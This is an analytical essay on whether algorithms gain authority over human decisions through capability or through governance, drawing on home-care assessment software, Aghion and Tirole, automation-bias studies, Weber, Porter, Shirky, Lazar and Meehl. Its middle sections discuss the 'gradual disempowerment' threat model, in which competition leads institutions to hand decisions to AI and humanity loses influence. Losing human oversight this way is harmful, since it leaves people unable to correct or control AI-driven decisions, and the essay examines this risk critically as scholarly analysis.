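# Does the authority of algorithms over human decisions come from capability or from governance?

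## What it means for an algorithm to have authority over a decision

Algorithms are computational procedures that turn data about a case into a score, category or recommendation. They now play a part in decisions about bail, welfare benefits, medical care, work and credit. An algorithm has authority over a decision when people treat its output as something to act on without first judging its merits in that case. Scholars disagree about where this authority comes from. Some hold that algorithms gain it because they predict and decide better than people do. Others hold that it comes from laws, budgets, procedures and control over data and infrastructure, and that whoever controls these can withhold it.

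Suppose an older woman applies for publicly funded help at home. An assessor visits her, asks about her mobility, her memory and the help she already has, and enters her answers in a form. Software converts them into one of several funding levels. The software's authority over the decision depends on what the agency does with that level.

The agency may show the computed level to the assessor as advice and leave the choice to her, which is decision support. It may make the computed level the default, which takes effect unless the assessor records reasons for another. She can still override the default by choosing a different level, but doing so now takes time and perhaps an awkward conversation with a supervisor. The agency may also bind the official to the computed level, though a person still signs the decision. In Australia, for example, officials decide home-care levels but must follow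 methods that the rules prescribe (Department of Health, Disability and Ageing, 2026). Or the software may issue the level without anyone considering the case, which makes it a fully automated decision. The agency could use the same formula, with the same errors, in all four arrangements.

### Delegation and capability

Engineers have long ranked such arrangements on a single scale. Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 list has ten levels, which *A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance* (2025) summarizes as running from a computer that offers no assistance to one that decides everything and acts autonomously. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, Shneiderman (2020) objects that the list makes every gain in automation look like a loss of human control. A surgical robot automates a good deal and still lets the surgeon make more precise incisions, whereas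 an airbag leaves no time for anyone to intervene. He therefore puts automation and human control on separate axes. The home-care software illustrates his point because it does the whole calculation in every arrangement, and only the assessor's power over the result varies.

Capability also needs its own axis, which is how well a system does its task. Evaluators can measure it against outcomes or against people doing the same task. For the home-care software, they might check whether the computed level matches the help applicants turn out to need, or compare it with the levels experienced assessors choose. Governance is the set of laws, budgets, contracts, procedures, and data and infrastructure arrangements that determine what a system may decide and who may overrule it.

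*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes five versions of an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on a computer. The versions have the same model, tools, working environment and user request, but differ in how much authority the agent has. In the first, the user plans the work and calls on the agent for help. In the second, the user and agent share the work, and the user can take over at any point. In the third, the agent plans and the user can comment or pause it, but may be unable to take control. In the fourth, the user approves consequential steps, and in the fifth, the user only observes. These are design sketches, so they show that developers can set authority independently of capability, but not whether developers usually do.

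At ExxonMobil, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) turned the same idea into a review procedure in *Separating Capability from Permission*. Reviewers first grade what a system can do, then weigh risk, accountability and whether anyone can reverse its actions before choosing how much it may do. Companies already treat staff this way. An employee who could do a job alone may still need someone to sign off on it. The procedure treats capability as an upper limit on permission, but this is a rule of prudence that other organisations don't have to follow. A legislature can require officials to follow a formula that performs badly, and any account of algorithmic authority has to allow for that case.

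### Authority on paper and in practice

Formal authority is the authority that a law or rule gives to an algorithm's output, for example by making it binding or the default. De facto authority is the authority the output has in practice, regardless of who has the formal right to decide. The distinction comes from the study of firms. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) separated the right to decide from effective control over decisions, which they called real authority, and modeled how someone who holds the right can lose the control.

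In the model, a superior and a subordinate face several projects that look alike until someone studies them. The superior learns what the projects are worth with probability *E* and the subordinate with probability *e*, and each must put in increasing effort to improve those chances. An informed superior picks the project she likes best. An uninformed superior approves whatever an informed subordinate proposes, because she might pick something worse and their interests overlap at least partly. The subordinate's proposal therefore determines the decision with probability (1 − *E*) × *e*. Suppose, for illustration, that a manager has time to study one file in five and her subordinate understands nine in ten. The subordinate then controls 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%, of the decisions that she formally makes. Overload and urgency raise this share even though the rules stay the same and the manager acts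 sensibly.

*Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies Aghion and Tirole's distinction between formal and real authority to AI. It argues that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority while managers keep the formal sign-off. The fit is imperfect because the subordinate in Aghion and Tirole's model has his own interests and works harder when he expects to get his way, whereas home-care software has no interests. But its designers and the agency that bought it do, and an assessor who lacks time to study a case ends up applying the balance they chose between cost and need.

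Laws that require a human decision often address only the formal side of authority. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 policy documents and found that 20 restrict "solely" automated decisions. Read literally, such restrictions no longer apply once a person is involved in almost any way, even if that person signs without opening the file. Green also reviews evidence of automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice even when other available information contradicts it. People act on wrong advice and fail to act when the system raises no alert. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) sets a stricter test, under which approval has substance only if the person can inspect the evidence and the objections, ask for further checks, and actually override or escalate.

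### Having authority and deserving it

Many definitions of algorithmic authority include people's approval of it. In a 2009 blog post, the writer Clay Shirky described it as the decision to regard an unmanaged process as authoritative when it draws value from untrustworthy sources and no person vouches for the result. Lustig (2022), in *Algorithmic Authority*, widened the idea to the "legitimate power" of algorithms to direct human action and to affect which information people consider true, following the sociologist Max Weber, who defined authority as leadership that people perceive as legitimate. *Perceiving AI as an Epistemic Authority or Algority* (2026) also defines it as perceived legitimacy. Its survey of 610 people found that those with more trust in automation were somewhat more willing to defer to AI in imagined scenarios, but the correlations were weak (0.15 to 0.26 where significant),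 and recruitment started from computer science students at one Italian university. The survey therefore provides little evidence of what welfare officials do when they are busy at work.

Defining authority by how people act is more useful for tracing its causes. By this definition, an assessor who adopts the computed level because she fears discipline gives it authority, even if she thinks it wrong and unfair. Whether the software deserves that authority is a separate question, and accuracy may not settle it. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026) argues that governments cannot legitimately delegate certain decisions, such as those that determine fundamental rights or exercise coercive power, however capable the technology. Someone could accept that argument and still observe that a government has delegated such a decision and that people obey the result.

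### Agreement and influence

An algorithm's influence is the share of decisions that differ from what the person would have decided without it. This share can be much smaller than the rate at which people agree with its recommendations. Suppose, as an invented example, that officials who see a score decide as it recommends in 70% of cases, but would have reached the recommended decision in 60% of cases without it. If seeing the score never leads an official to decide against its recommendation, it changes the decision in 10% of cases, and most of the agreement would have occurred anyway.

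*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) sorts yes-or-no decisions into four classes by what the person would do with and without the recommendation. The last two columns below apply these classes to the invented example.

| Class of decision | Matches the score when hidden? | Matches the score when shown? | Share, if nobody reacts against the score | Share, if some do |
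|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always aligned | Yes | Yes | 60% | 55% |
| Never aligned | No | No | 30% | 25% |
| Yielding | No | Yes | 10% | 15% |
| Contrarian | Yes | No | 0% | 5% |

In both columns, officials agreed with the score in 60% of cases without seeing it and 70% with it, yet the score changed 10% of decisions in one column and 20% in the other. The gap in agreement equals yielding decisions (those changed to match the score) minus contrarian ones (those changed to go against it), while influence equals their sum, so the gap gives only a minimum for influence. On these figures, influence could in principle reach 70%, but only if seeing the score made officials decide against it in 30% of all cases. For comparison, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed a Wisconsin trial of a pretrial risk score in which a judge agreed with the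 recommendation in 69.9% of cases without seeing it and 75.5% with it.

To measure how much seeing an algorithm's recommendation changes officials' agreement with it, an experimenter needs the recommendation in every case, including those where the official doesn't see it. The software stores each recommendation, a random draw determines whether the official sees it, and the experimenter compares agreement in the two groups. An agency that logs agreement only when officials see the recommendation has data for only one group.

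Officials also change as they use an algorithm, which makes it harder to define what they would have decided without it. Wang and Baiocchi distinguish the effects of seeing a recommendation for the first time, having grown used to it, and losing it after long use. They define these effects on outcomes such as patients' health, but the same comparisons work for decisions. An assessor who has relied on the software for a year may judge an unaided case differently from a colleague who never had it. What she would have decided alone could then mean her decision if the software were removed now, or her decision if she had never used it. In Wang and Baiocchi's simple model of growing automation bias, the share of decisions in which people yield to the algorithm rises with exposure towards a ceiling. Few experiments could detect this. Of the 274 randomised trials they reviewed, 51 examined how effects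 change with repeated exposure or linger afterwards, and the median trial collected 28 decisions from each participant.

Where rules bind the official to the level the software computes, hiding the output is no use for measuring the software's influence, because that level takes effect either way. An evaluator can instead ask a second assessor to choose a level without seeing the output, and count how often the two levels differ. If they rarely differ, the software has full formal authority but little influence. Some trials compare officials who see the output with officials who don't. If software has already selected the cases or the options, these trials can't measure the effect of that selection, because it applies to both groups.

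### What override rates can and cannot tell

An override rate is much easier to obtain than a randomised trial, but a low rate can have several causes. Suppose that assessors depart from the computed level in 2% of cases. They may have examined each file and agreed. They may have learned from experience to trust the software and now examine little. Their caseload may leave them no time to examine more. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) quotes Wagner and colleagues, who also list missing context and missing skills among the reasons people "rubber stamp" a prepared decision. Assessors may fear a reprimand, or prefer to put part of the blame for a mistake on the software. Or the rules may forbid overriding, as Lauren Liao, writing for Aged Care Guide, reports of the Australian tool, in which case the rate is zero whatever the assessors think.

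If officials rarely override the formula because they lack time, overrides should rise when caseloads fall. If they rarely override it because they have good reason to trust it, overrides should rise when the formula gets worse and officials can see that it has. One year's override rate is not enough to tell these explanations apart. Officials would also rarely override a formula built to reproduce their past decisions, but such a formula would change almost none of their decisions.

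An assessor who may not change the computed level might still change the answers that produce it, so an override rate of zero does not prove that people have lost all control. A high rate can also be misleading. If an assessor would have chosen level 3 but sees a computed level 7 and settles on 6, the log records an override even though the software has moved her by three levels.

### Changing one thing at a time

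The dispute between capability and governance is a causal one. It concerns how an algorithm's authority changes when one of them changes and the other does not. If people defer more to a better formula under the same statute, caseload and override form, capability has an effect of its own. Governance has one if people defer more or less to the same formula after an agency rewrites the override form.

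Ordinary observation rarely separates the effects of capability and governance. Agencies may grant more authority to systems they believe to be accurate, so capable systems and permissive rules tend to occur together. Capability can also work through governance, as when good results persuade a legislature to make a score binding. The rule is then the immediate cause of deference, but accuracy led to the rule, so either side can cite the case as evidence. Governance may also affect capability. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, by Athey, Bryan and Gans, presents a model in which an organisation that wants its staff to keep studying cases is more likely to leave decisions with them and to invest less in the AI's reliability. Capability then depends partly on who holds authority. The most informative cases are those where either capability or governance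 changed for reasons unrelated to the other.

The concept of governance also needs limits. People have permitted, funded and supplied data to every algorithm in use. If that were enough to attribute an algorithm's authority to governance, no case could count against that explanation. Lustig remarks that algorithms do things because people programmed them, users trust them and regulators allow them. This is true, but regulators also allow plenty of algorithms that everyone ignores. Governance can explain authority only if it means a particular arrangement, such as a clause in a statute, a form on which people must give written reasons or a contract over records. An observer must be able to identify the arrangement without first looking at how much people defer to the algorithm, and it must differ between the situations being compared.

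The capability view can be stretched in the same way. An agency that adopts a mediocre formula because it is cheap is responding to its budget, and calling cheapness a capability would hide that. Habit, reputation and screen layout can also increase deference, but they count as neither capability nor governance unless a rule or contract fixes them. If officials kept deferring to a poor formula that no rule, target or deadline protected, that would be evidence against both views.

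## Theories of why algorithms gain authority

### Systems that know people better than they know themselves

The best-known capability argument comes from the historian Yuval Noah Harari. ArtsJournal's *In the Church of Big Data* (2016) quotes his prediction that "authority will shift from humans to algorithms" once Big Data systems know him better than he knows himself. He gave the reasoning in his 2018 book *21 Lessons for the 21st Century*, and the relevant passages appear in Harari's *A Future Without Free Will*. The premises run roughly as follows:

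1. People treat their own feelings as the authority on what to study, whom to marry and how to vote. This has made practical sense, because no outsider could understand those feelings as well as the person who has them.
2. Feelings are biochemical processes, so an outsider with enough biological knowledge, computing power and data could read and predict them.
3. Biologists and computer scientists are supplying the knowledge and the computing power, and companies are collecting the data.
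4. A system that combines all three will advise people better than their feelings do.
5. People will learn from experience that the advice is better. They will follow it more often and gradually lose the ability to decide without it.

He concludes that authority will "probably" pass to computers, which is more cautious than his wording in 2016. He also ties the argument to a claim that free will is a myth, but the argument doesn't depend on that claim. A person could choose freely and still find that a system is better than she is at predicting what she will enjoy.

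In the Nautilus interview *Yuval Noah Harari Is Worried About Our Souls*, Harari says that to gain authority, an algorithm's recommendations only have to be better than human decisions on average. His example is Google Maps, whose users lose their feel for a city after a couple of years of following it. They keep formal authority over the route, but de facto authority moves to the software. Harari attributes this shift to the software's good track record and the loss of skill that follows.

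The weak point is the assumption that better advice leads to trust. A driver finds out within the hour whether a route was any good and can try another tomorrow. Someone who takes an algorithm's advice on whom to marry gets few attempts and never finds out how the alternative would have gone. If people learn to trust algorithms through experience, algorithms should gain authority over routes and films well before careers and marriages, where people would have to judge an algorithm by its reputation.

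The argument also concerns people who take advice about their own lives, whereas in bail, benefits or hiring, one person uses the algorithm to decide about another. In Noema's *Human History 'Will End When Men Become Gods'*, Harari imagines a company that rejects a job applicant "Because the algorithm said no" and cannot explain further. The applicant never learned to trust the algorithm, but the company, which controls the job, either did or found it convenient. Harari also imagines algorithms that predict which advertisement will sell someone a fizzy drink and report it to the manufacturer. Such a system may predict the customer's behaviour very well, but she isn't deferring to it, because she doesn't know what it predicted.

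Harari's argument already includes governance. In his formula, biological knowledge multiplied by computing power multiplied by data equals the ability to "hack humans". Because the terms multiply, a law that kept data from a company would reduce that ability however good its biology and computers were. He calls regulating the ownership of data the key to stopping a small elite from taking all wealth and power. Harari (2018), in *Why Technology Favors Tyranny*, argues that whoever ignores privacy and pools the records of a billion people will get much better algorithms than someone with partial records on a million. At Davos in January 2026, according to Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026), he asked leaders whether their countries would recognise AIs as legal persons, which could hold property and bring lawsuits. On his own account, then, laws help determine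 how capable the systems become, whom they serve and what they may own, so his position is much less deterministic than its slogan suggests.

### Competition between institutions

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make a capability argument that doesn't depend on anyone trusting an algorithm. They worry that humanity could permanently lose its influence over economies, cultures and states without any AI system seizing power.

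One theory starts from the claim that institutions serve people partly because they depend on those people. People steer institutions deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, but they also supply labour, taxes and soldiers. About 60% of American GDP goes to pay for labour. A government that relies on taxes from its workers has a reason to educate them, whether or not its officials care about them.

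AI then competes with these workers. As systems improve at cognitive tasks, they make better and faster decisions about investment, supply chains and the use of resources. Firms that insist on strict human oversight lose out to firms that hand decisions over, and states that rely on people for defence or administration lose out to rival states that don't. People therefore make a shrinking share of decisions, even if most of them would prefer otherwise. Once institutions can run without people, strikes and boycotts lose much of their force, and governments have less reason to heed voters. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and can give less attention to their citizens.

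One theory attributes the authority of algorithms mainly to competition. A manager who thinks it unwise to delegate decisions to an algorithm may do so anyway because a rival will. This theory is most convincing where results are easy to measure and the losers go out of business, as in trading or logistics. It is less convincing for an agency that assesses older people for home care, because no rival will take over its applicants if it decides slowly or badly.

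For governments, Kulveit and colleagues therefore add other motives. Software may be cheaper than officials in the long run, and it doesn't take bribes, build an independent power base or refuse orders on grounds of conscience. A ruler might want such a system even if it judged cases worse than officials do. The motives they list for firms are also mixed, including the low cost of copying an AI system and the minimum wages, safety standards and payroll taxes that apply to human workers but have few equivalents for AI. Legislatures wrote those rules and could change them. Capability is therefore only one of several pressures in the argument, which is about whatever makes an institution more competitive.

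Sahoo (2026) extends this idea in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, arguing that institutions come to treat human deliberation as an expensive bottleneck and remove it, while people go on voting and keep their formal authority. In his simulation, human capacity declines beyond recovery within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 with some safeguards. These figures come from a model of a speculative future, so they are weak evidence of what will happen.

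### Rules, offices and distrust

The governance theories are older, and several predate computers. Max Weber's *Economy and Society*, published after his death in 1920, distinguishes three reasons people obey commands: tradition, a leader's exceptional personal qualities, and a belief in validly enacted rules. Weber called authority based on the last of these legal authority, and later writers usually call it legal-rational. People under it obey an office, within the limits that the rules set for that office, so they can accept a tax demand as binding even if they think the clerk who issued it is incompetent.

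A computed funding level can bind an assessor in the same way. She follows it because a valid rule prescribes it, and she must do so even if she thinks it is inaccurate. Weber discussed the idea of a judge as a machine that takes in the papers and the fee and delivers a verdict. Yet he also thought that bureaucracy had spread because it was faster, more precise and more predictable than other kinds of administration. In his account, capability helps explain why rulers adopted bureaucracy, while legality explains why people obey a particular order from it.

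Weber's theory doesn't explain why anyone would write a rule that makes a formula binding. In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter argued that officials turn to strict calculation when powerful outsiders distrust them. He described quantification as a way of "making decisions without seeming to decide". Nineteenth-century French state engineers calculated costs and benefits, but they belonged to a secure elite and kept plenty of room for judgment. The US Army Corps of Engineers had to defend its dams and canals against electric utilities, railways and rival agencies. Under that pressure, officials developed uniform rules for cost-benefit analysis in the twentieth century.

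Porter's theory explains how a weak tool can gain authority. An agency accused of favouritism can protect itself with any formula that treats like cases alike and that outsiders can check, even if experienced staff would judge better. The theory also implies that professionals with secure standing will avoid even good formulas. A formula protects an agency less once it produces results the public finds absurd, because those results give critics something new to attack. The theory therefore predicts that agencies will defer to procedures their critics accept, and that accuracy will matter to the extent that critics can notice errors.

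### Code, designers and data

In Weber's and Porter's accounts, people read a rule and obey it. The sociologist A. Aneesh noticed that software can do without this step. He studied programmers in India who worked for American companies, and in *Virtual Migration* (2006) he coined the term "algocracy" for a form of organisation in which programs structure what people can do by building the possible actions into the software. Markets, by contrast, coordinate people through prices, and bureaucracies do so through rules and supervisors. A clerk can break a written rule and face the consequences, but an assessor can't enter a funding level that the home-care form doesn't accept, whether or not she thinks the listed levels are right.

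In "The Threat of Algocracy" (2016), the philosopher John Danaher widened the term "algocracy" to cover any system of governance that algorithms organise and structure. He adapted an argument about rule by experts. If some public decisions have better and worse outcomes, and algorithms find the better ones more reliably than people do, then there is a case for letting algorithms make those decisions. This argument rests on capability, but Danaher's worry is about procedure. He feared that the people who live under the decisions would no longer be able to follow the reasoning or take part in it, and he doubted that transparency or human review would fully solve this.

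"From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies" (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) examines what happened to officials' discretion as Dutch agencies automated student grants and traffic fines. Officials first decided cases one by one, then worked at screens that guided them through each case, and eventually computers processed most cases without them. Bovens and Zouridis concluded that discretion had moved to the people who turn a statute into software. These people must decide, for example, how a program treats a student who spends half the week at a parent's house. Their choice then applies to every such student, though no legislator voted on it and no caseworker can see it. Saying that "the algorithm" has authority over these students hides the role of the designers and the managers who approved their work.

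Legal scholars have extended this reasoning to data and infrastructure. Lawrence Lessig argued in *Code* (1999) that software design regulates behaviour alongside law, social norms and markets. Julie Cohen described in *Between Truth and Power* (2019) how platforms use contracts, trade secrecy and technical control over access to hold data much as owners would. Salomé Viljoen added in "A Relational Theory of Data Governance" (2021) that data about one person allow companies to draw conclusions about others who resemble her, so no individual can control those conclusions by withholding consent. On these accounts, an algorithm can make decisions about people only while somebody can collect, buy or demand their records and join them with records that other organisations hold.

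According to *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age*, a state may have formal authority over a system and still depend on private companies for the data, connectivity and computing power behind it. A regulator can order a company to be transparent but be unable to tell whether it has complied. The problem is often worst in the Global South, where companies based elsewhere may control the infrastructure and have more technical and legal resources than the regulator.

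It is difficult to test whether authority comes from capability or governance because data affect both what a system may do and how well it does it. If a court forbids an agency to link tax and housing records, the agency's model may lose authority because it now predicts badly or because it can no longer cover most cases. To tell which, an observer would need to check whether its predictions got worse for the people it still covers. If they did not, and officials stopped using the model anyway, the loss came from governance.

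### Authority as a social agreement

Clay Shirky's *The emergence of algorithmic authority*, which opened the modern discussion in 2009, falls between the two families. It describes the stages by which a system such as Google's search ranking gains authority. The system starts as only a tool, then becomes a valuable one as its good results lead people to trust it. It becomes an authority when people realise that others in their group trust it too, because looking something up there then settles the question for the group.

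A good track record therefore isn't enough to give an algorithm authority. One of two equally accurate systems could have more authority because members of a group know that they all use it. Shirky borrowed a formula from the philosopher John Searle, who analysed social facts as cases where X counts as Y in context C. Wikipedia, for example, counts as an acceptable source in some groups but not in others. Shirky described a range from settling a bet in a bar to defending a dissertation, and he thought most uses of algorithmic authority were still closer to settling the bet.

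Shirky was writing about groups that reach such an agreement informally, but a legislature can also declare that X counts as Y. If a statute makes a computed level the official measure of need, the level has that status in every home-care office, whether or not good results ever earned it anyone's trust. People can stop using Wikipedia when it disappoints them, but an assessor has to use the computed level until the legislature amends the statute.

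*Algorithmic Authority: The Case of Bitcoin* (2015), by Caitlin Lustig and Bonnie Nardi, draws on interviews and a survey of people who used the digital currency. The users preferred the algorithm's authority to that of conventional institutions, which they considered untrustworthy. But they did not trust it blindly, and they accepted that people still had to exercise judgment. Porter's officials adopted calculation because others distrusted them, while Bitcoin's users wanted an algorithm to replace official backing because they distrusted officials. In both cases the appeal depended on what people thought of the alternative, which a measure of the algorithm's accuracy wouldn't capture.

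The study can't show how the general public would react, because people who distrust banks are more likely to use Bitcoin. Bitcoin also has its own governance. In March 2013, one version of its software accepted transactions that another rejected, which split the shared ledger. The code could not determine which version people should run, so developers asked the operators of large mining pools, which process transactions, to return to the older one, and enough of them did to end the split.

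### When governing by algorithm is legitimate

Lazar (2024), in *Governing the Algorithmic City*, asks when algorithms should have authority. He focuses on what he calls algorithmic intermediaries, the systems through which people now deal with one another, such as search engines, social media, online marketplaces and software for managing workers.

Lazar defines power as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes. A marketplace can ruin a seller by moving her down the search results. Meta removed the option of groping another user's avatar by building a personal boundary into its virtual world, Horizons, whereas a law could only forbid the act and punish it afterwards. Lazar says this power generally belongs to the people who design or deploy the system. He thinks they can exercise it properly, rather than simply give it up, if they pursue justified ends, follow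 legitimate procedures and have the authority to govern in that area. By "authority" he means a right to rule, not merely people's compliance.

Better performance mainly helps to justify the ends an algorithm serves. A platform could remove abusive messages accurately and by a fair procedure, and its users could still ask who gave the company the right to police their conversations. Lazar's account excludes tools such as the risk models that judges consult, because they inform a decision-maker rather than carry communication between people, but his three standards still seem useful for assessing them. A court could accept that a score predicts well and still object that a private vendor, or a legislature that never debated it, had no right to decide what counts as high risk.

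Legitimacy can also affect whether an algorithm keeps its authority. If judges, voters or staff decide that a system has no right to rule, they may take its authority away, even if it is accurate. This depends on their having the means to act, which is the main subject of dispute in 2026.

### The dispute over gradual disempowerment

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity*, objects that accounts such as that of Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that speeds up the loss of human influence and none that slows it down. He lists several social mechanisms that could redirect events:

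- People who lose out from a technology organise against it. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters made protection from AI a demand in their 2023 strike.
- Early choices become hard to reverse. Parliament settled Britain's railway "gauge war" by statute in 1846, and the Union's victory in the Civil War helped to make one gauge standard in the United States, where there had been more than twenty.
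- Countries have different institutions. The European Union, China and the United States already regulate AI in different ways, so he expects AI to spread at different speeds and with different results.
- Individuals push back when they feel that someone is taking away a freedom they value, which psychologists call reactance.

Jedlička adds that the expectation of very powerful AI might cause a social rupture before such AI exists. He calls this a "social singularity", as distinct from a technological one.

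His charge that the earlier work contains no opposing forces is slightly overstated. Kulveit and colleagues consider whether states, markets and culture might keep one another in check, and devote a section to why this could fail. They also discuss strikes, protests and revolutions. The disagreement is about whether resistance would work, and the historical examples support both sides. The loom-breakers' direct impact was short-lived, as Jedlička says of machine-breaking in general, and power looms spread.

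Timing seems to matter most. A strike hurts an employer who needs the strikers, so people who organise while institutions still depend on them can win laws and contracts that are hard to undo later. If they wait until AI can do their jobs, they have much less to bargain with. One reason to expect early action, according to Jedlička, is that the workers now at risk are often skilled professionals who may be better able to organise. Neither side has measured how quickly workers' bargaining power falls as AI improves, so it is hard to say who is right.

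Jedlička's point about early choices may matter most for the narrower question of why algorithms have authority. Lock-in often comes less from technical superiority than from sunk costs, routines and the need to coordinate. An agency that has trained its staff and written its contracts around a mediocre formula may keep it after a better one appears. But Jedlička doesn't specify when each mechanism should prevail, and he allows that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time, or end in something like it. This makes his claim that the future will branch quite safe and hard to test.

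In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) consider AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they argue that how fast people and organisations change will limit the pace of its effects more than its capabilities will. They reject both the view that superintelligence will remove this limit and the opposite tendency to treat existing professions and institutions as fixed and insist that technology fit around them.

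Medicine is their main example. AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks, so faster discovery alone won't bring treatments to patients much sooner. They would ask next how to make testing faster. In an earlier AI Snake Oil essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor give the general reason for expecting delay. New AI methods, the applications developers build with them, and the adoption of those applications proceed on different timescales. They expected the largest economic and social effects to take decades.

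The November 2026 essay announces a research organisation and states its outlook, so it offers hypotheses more than evidence. It mentions resistance to self-driving cars "despite their being safer than humans", which would be an example of a capable tool that lacks authority. But Kapoor and colleagues criticise this resistance, and they want institutions to reform so that society can benefit from what AI can do. They treat capability as a reason to change the rules, though capability alone doesn't change them.

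### Competition can also reshape the rules

Kulveit and colleagues argue that even if algorithms get their authority from rules, competition shapes those rules too. A company that profits from replacing people can spend money on lobbying and swaying public opinion, and success there brings it more profit. The tobacco industry influenced both policy and culture in this way for decades, and AI companies already have an incentive to oppose some regulation. Countries face a similar pressure. One that restricts AI to protect its citizens' influence gives up some growth, so the most powerful economies may be those whose people have the least say. The incentive to get around a limit also grows with the value it sacrifices. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect mandatory human oversight and similar limits to serve mostly as stopgaps, especially without international coordination.

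The reply is a serious objection to the idea that legislators can grant or withhold algorithms' authority regardless of what the algorithms can do. It also makes the capability view a claim about where statutes and contracts come from. That claim implies that rules will loosen after AI improves, and soonest in the sectors or countries under the most competitive pressure.

Economic power need not favour the better tool, though. The vendor of a mediocre scoring system can lobby to keep it mandatory, and a profession can lobby to keep a good one out. In the tobacco example, an industry used its wealth to protect a harmful product. Competition would give authority to capable systems only if the organisations that gained from capability had more political influence than those that gained from the existing arrangement.

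### Capability as an option

These arguments leave room for an interaction view, on which capability creates an option and governance determines its use. Jedlička cites a fitting metaphor from the historian Alex Roland's *War and Technology* (2016), in which technology opens a door and people decide whether to walk through. People also have to invent the technology, and those who want to use it may pay others to develop it, so the decisions to invent and adopt it are not fully separate.

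Stated this loosely, the view could fit any outcome, so it needs three more specific claims. When people are free to use or ignore an algorithm, deference should rise as they observe it performing better. When a rule makes the algorithm's output binding, compliance should depend on the rule and its enforcement, and greater accuracy should have little effect until someone revises the rule. When a rule, a budget or a lack of data keeps the algorithm out, better performance should have little effect until that obstacle is removed.

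Evidence could contradict each of these. If officials who were free to choose ignored accuracy, capability would matter less than the view implies. It would matter more if officials widely defied a binding formula because it was bad, or secretly relied on a forbidden one because it was good. The view also has to define "option" loosely, because a formula needs very little capability before an agency can adopt it. It may only have to produce a number for every case, cheaply and without obviously absurd results.

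### Weak tools with power and strong tools without it

Every theory predicts that people will defer to an accurate algorithm when the rules support it. Their predictions differ when the rules support an inaccurate algorithm or don't support an accurate one.

| Source of authority | Weak tool that a rule makes binding | Strong tool with no rule behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from experience (Harari) | People comply on paper and work around it as they notice errors | People take it up unprompted and rely on it more each year |
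| Competition (Kulveit and colleagues) | It survives mainly where no rival can exploit its errors | Institutions adopt it or lose ground, and rules against it weaken |
| Legality and distrust (Weber, Porter) | It lasts while the rule stands and critics accept the procedure | It remains advice, above all among secure professionals |
| Control of design and data (Bovens and Zouridis, Cohen) | It lasts until someone changes the software, contract or data access | It has no effect on cases that its owners cannot reach |
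| Social agreement (Shirky) | It lacks authority beyond what the law declares | It gains authority once people see their peers relying on it |
| Interaction of capability and governance | Compliance follows the rule and its enforcement | Use grows only where rules, budgets and data leave room |

How officials respond when they discover a weak tool's errors helps show where its authority comes from. Suppose the home-care formula gives too little help to people with dementia. If assessors start describing these applicants' needs in stronger terms to get a higher level from the software, the formula is losing de facto authority while keeping its formal authority. That would support the argument from experience. If they record the answers faithfully and apply levels they believe are wrong, the formula's authority comes from the rule that requires them to use it. The timing of a later reversal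 would also be evidence, because Porter's theory predicts one when the formula stops protecting the agency from its critics, which could be long after staff knew the formula was poor.

The best evidence for the capability theories would come from people adopting a strong tool that no rule requires them to use. The spread of AI assistants among workers whose employers never required them would fit the argument from experience, while clinicians' long reluctance to use statistical formulas that matched or beat their judgment would fit Porter's argument. Either case counts as evidence only if the people involved could see how well the tool performed. If nobody showed them the results, their indifference is weak evidence of how they respond to capability.

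The argument from competition is harder to disprove, because its supporters can always say that the pressure needs more time. Comparing countries over the same period partly avoids this problem. If the argument is right, and two countries have access to the same system but only one faces strong rivals, that country should relax its restrictions first. If restrictions instead fall in whichever country has a budget crisis or a change of government, and competitive pressure doesn't affect the timing, then the rules depend on something other than competition.

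## Clinicians and statistical formulas since 1954

For about a century, psychologists and doctors have had accurate formulas for predicting what patients, students and prisoners will do, but they have mostly gone on using their own judgment. The psychologist Paul Meehl set out the problem in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. He compared two ways of combining information about a person. In the clinical method, a professional thinks the evidence over, perhaps discusses it with colleagues, and reaches a judgment. In the statistical method, a clerk applies a fixed rule to the evidence, such as an equation or a table of past outcomes.

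Meehl limited the comparison to predictions with a few possible outcomes, such as whether a parolee would reoffend, and to cases where the clinician had at least the information that went into the formula. He also distinguished the kind of information from the way of combining it. A psychiatrist's impression that a patient is withdrawn can go into an equation just as a test score can, so an equation's greater accuracy doesn't show that tests are better than interviews.

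### How a simple formula works

In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess published a study of 3,000 men paroled from Illinois prisons that used one of the oldest formulas, a simple tally. He listed 21 factors, including age, type of offence and previous convictions, and counted how many were in each man's favour. Recht (2025) reports in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* that one of the 68 men with at least 16 favourable factors reoffended, compared with 19 of the 25 who had fewer than five. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, describe the study as the earliest comparison they know of between informal and formal prediction.

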